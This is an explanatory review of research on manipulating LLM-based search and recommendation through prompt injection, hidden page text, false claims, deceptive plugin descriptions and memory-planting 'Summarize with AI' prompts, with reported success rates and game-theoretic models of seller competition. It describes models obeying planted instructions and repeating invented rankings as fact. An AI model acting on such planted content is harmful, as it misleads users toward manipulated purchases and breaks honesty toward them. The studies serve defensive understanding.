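*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity in early 2024 with 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. Some pages contained instructions to the model in tiny text that matched the background, so visitors could not see them.

When Bing chose between two similar cameras, it recommended the one whose page contained an injection 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing always recommended both cameras when neither page contained an injection, so the injection worked by making Bing leave out the other camera. With an injection, an invented camera could also compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended it in 59.4% of answers, up from 34.0% without the injection, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

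An injection can also affect products on other pages. Nestaas and colleagues put one on a news page to make Bing cite only a different news provider. This worked at most 25% of the time, whereas injections on a product's own page worked in 95% to 100% of trials. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page with the injection. A seller could therefore discredit a rival from an apparently unrelated website and deny involvement.

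The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus choose between news plugins, which are external tools that a chatbot can call. Rewriting a plugin's description raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90% in some cases. Extreme false accusations against the other plugins were enough to sway the models, even without a command to choose the favored one, but ordinary praise was not. A defense that only stops models from obeying planted commands would miss such accusations.

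Most of the search queries named the researchers' own domain, which a real shopper would not do. To check whether this mattered, the researchers added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked about the lab with ordinary queries. Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 trials in which it read the page, across three models, and the injection also succeeded in all five trials on Bing. However, a search for one research lab has few competing pages, so its results are easier to manipulate than those of a search for cameras.

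Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft began building more protections. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported manipulations of Copilot. The attacks may therefore succeed less often on current systems than they did in 2024.

### A 2026 test on Claude

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for recommendations, such as the best restaurants or hotels in a city, and saved the real pages that Anthropic's web tools found. They then edited a copy of one page and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order. An attacking model could revise the edit up to 20 times, using the tested model's answers as feedback.

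The chosen business came first in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with unedited pages. Because 20 attempts make a chance success more likely, the researchers also tested each successful edit in ten new sessions. The business came first in 94% of these sessions on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

The trials covered only four questions, and some used techniques the researchers had chosen because they had worked earlier, so the 50% is not a general success rate. The trials also replayed saved pages, which leaves out the retrieval and filtering of a live search.

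False rankings and praise written as normal page content put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible instructions. Sonnet sometimes recognized the instructions and named the page they came from. But in one run it repeated an invented ranking and review count as fact, after attributing a similar claim to the business.

In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on search engines. Newer models may have become better at resisting planted instructions but not as good at resisting false claims. The two studies used different models and setups, so this comparison is tentative.

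### What companies already do

Over 60 days, Microsoft security researchers found 50 prompts that 31 companies, in industries including finance and health, were using to try to influence AI recommendations. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saved this instruction could favor the company in later conversations.

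Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a code package and a link generator, whose makers advertised them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". It did not report how often the prompts worked, but noted that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

In April 2026 Google described other companies' web pages that contained instructions for AI assistants to promote one business over others. An automated SEO tool seemed to have written one of these texts. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. However, it listed SEO separately from the types it labeled malicious, so the rise may not apply to product promotion.

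In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches. About eight pages per million contained an injection. Including two other sources, they found about 15,400 injections. The 1,040 that promoted content or products came from only 35 hosts.

Most of the injections probably have little effect. When the researchers had 13 models summarize pages containing them, the models followed them in at most 8% of cases, and in about 1% or fewer when the input preserved the page's structure.

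None of these three investigations reports a company using an optimized string, but they would probably have missed one. Google searched for readable phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues, and Microsoft examined links. Khodayari and colleagues considered measuring perplexity, which could have revealed gibberish, but found it too computationally demanding for so many pages. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that sellers don't use STS. A stronger reason to doubt that they do is that readable text is easier to produce and usually works better.

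### Why every seller might manipulate

Nestaas and colleagues tested what happens when competing sellers use injections, with four products on Bing and Perplexity. A seller did better by adding an injection, no matter how many rivals already used one. But as more sellers did so, the search engines recommended all the products less often than when nobody used injections. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained injections.

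*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models manipulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do it. Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because users trust the answers less.

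The table shows each seller's expected profit if manipulation works half the time, costs 0.05 and leaves 40% of the market when both sellers succeed. A seller who spent $50 to compete for $1,000 in profit, for example, would have a cost of 0.05.

| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A: 0.50, B: 0.50 | A: 0.25, B: 0.70 |
| A manipulates | A: 0.70, B: 0.25 | A: 0.375, B: 0.375 |

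Manipulating raises A's profit from 0.50 to 0.70 if B refrains, and from 0.25 to 0.375 if B also manipulates. The same is true for B, so both manipulate and each gets 0.375 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both refrained.

Hu's model represents the harm to shoppers from less useful answers only through the smaller market. It assumes that the two products are perfect substitutes, so it leaves out the harm to someone who wants a cheap coffee machine but buys an expensive one because of a manipulated answer.

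Sellers who compete repeatedly may have a reason to hold back. Suppose each refrains until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. Refraining pays if a seller values next period's profit at a high enough fraction δ of this period's:

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

With the numbers above, δ must be at least 0.62. The threshold falls as manipulation becomes more expensive, so Hu suggests better security and stricter legal penalties. But the calculation only applies if sellers can detect a rival's manipulation. In practice they mostly see rankings and traffic, which makes it harder to punish the right seller. Hidden text and strings would make it harder still.

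A partial defense can make manipulation more attractive. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the other values stay the same. If manipulation always works, sellers refrain because the resulting contest would destroy too much of the market. If a defense lowers the success rate to 50%, the contest does less damage and manipulation becomes worthwhile. At 30%, the gain is too small and sellers refrain again. This result depends on sellers being unable to choose a weaker attack themselves. If they could, they might choose the 50% version even without the defense.

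The dilemma also arises only if the method works well enough to cover its cost. A seller who manipulates alone gains p/2 − c, which is negative if the method rarely succeeds. Hu estimates success rates of 80% to 95% from StealthRank's mean ranks, but the same formula would give 50% to an unedited product placed at random in a ten-item list. GEO-Bench, which Hu co-wrote, later found much smaller gains for StealthRank and almost none for STS. The model is therefore more relevant to readable text that works than to STS.

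### When several sellers rewrite honestly

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied competition between sellers who improve their descriptions without planting commands. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations and general questions. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement. No method gave one with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on retail products every method lowered the average rank slightly.

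For retail products on GPT-4o-mini, the best method was adding a summary for the model at the top of the description, which raised products by an average of 0.36 places. Moving the unedited description to the first position in the prompt raised them by 2.77 places. Ordinary SEO may therefore be a better investment for many sellers, since a higher search rank can also put a product earlier in the prompt.

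Puerto and colleagues then varied how many of the ten sellers in a list used the same method, from one to all ten. The average gain per seller fell as more of them adopted it and approached zero when everyone did. In the test by Nestaas and colleagues, all sellers became worse off. Part of this difference comes from the measurement. In Puerto and colleagues' product task, the model had to recommend five products, so one could rise only if another fell. The search engines in the earlier test could recommend fewer products or none.

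Hu's model can represent honest rewriting by assuming that the market doesn't shrink. With the same success rate and cost, each seller still has a reason to rewrite, but if both do, each gets 0.45 instead of 0.50. That loss is only the cost of the work, and shoppers may benefit from clearer descriptions.

### Where ordinary marketing ends

Businesses have long adapted their pages to search engines, and it would be strange to forbid them to do the same for language models. In the camera test, Bing favored established brands until the unknown product's page contained an injection. If honest editing had a similar effect, it could help small sellers with good new products compete. But large companies can pay for such work too, and results from C-SEO Bench suggest that an early advantage would shrink as rivals copied the method.

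It is hard to decide which edits are acceptable. Puerto and colleagues consider honest rewriting ethical because sellers change only documents they own. Ownership is too weak a test, since a seller can also put a hidden command or an STS on its own page.

Search companies already had some rules for traditional search engine optimization (SEO). Nestaas and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google recommended practices such as descriptive web addresses but prohibited keyword stuffing and link farming, the creation of links merely to raise a page's rank. Matching a page's wording to what people search for was acceptable. But a language model may treat a page's claim to sell the best and cheapest phones as true even if it is false, and a platform that wanted to penalize such pages would have to check their claims.

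An STS is an easier case, because it makes no claims that a platform would have to check.
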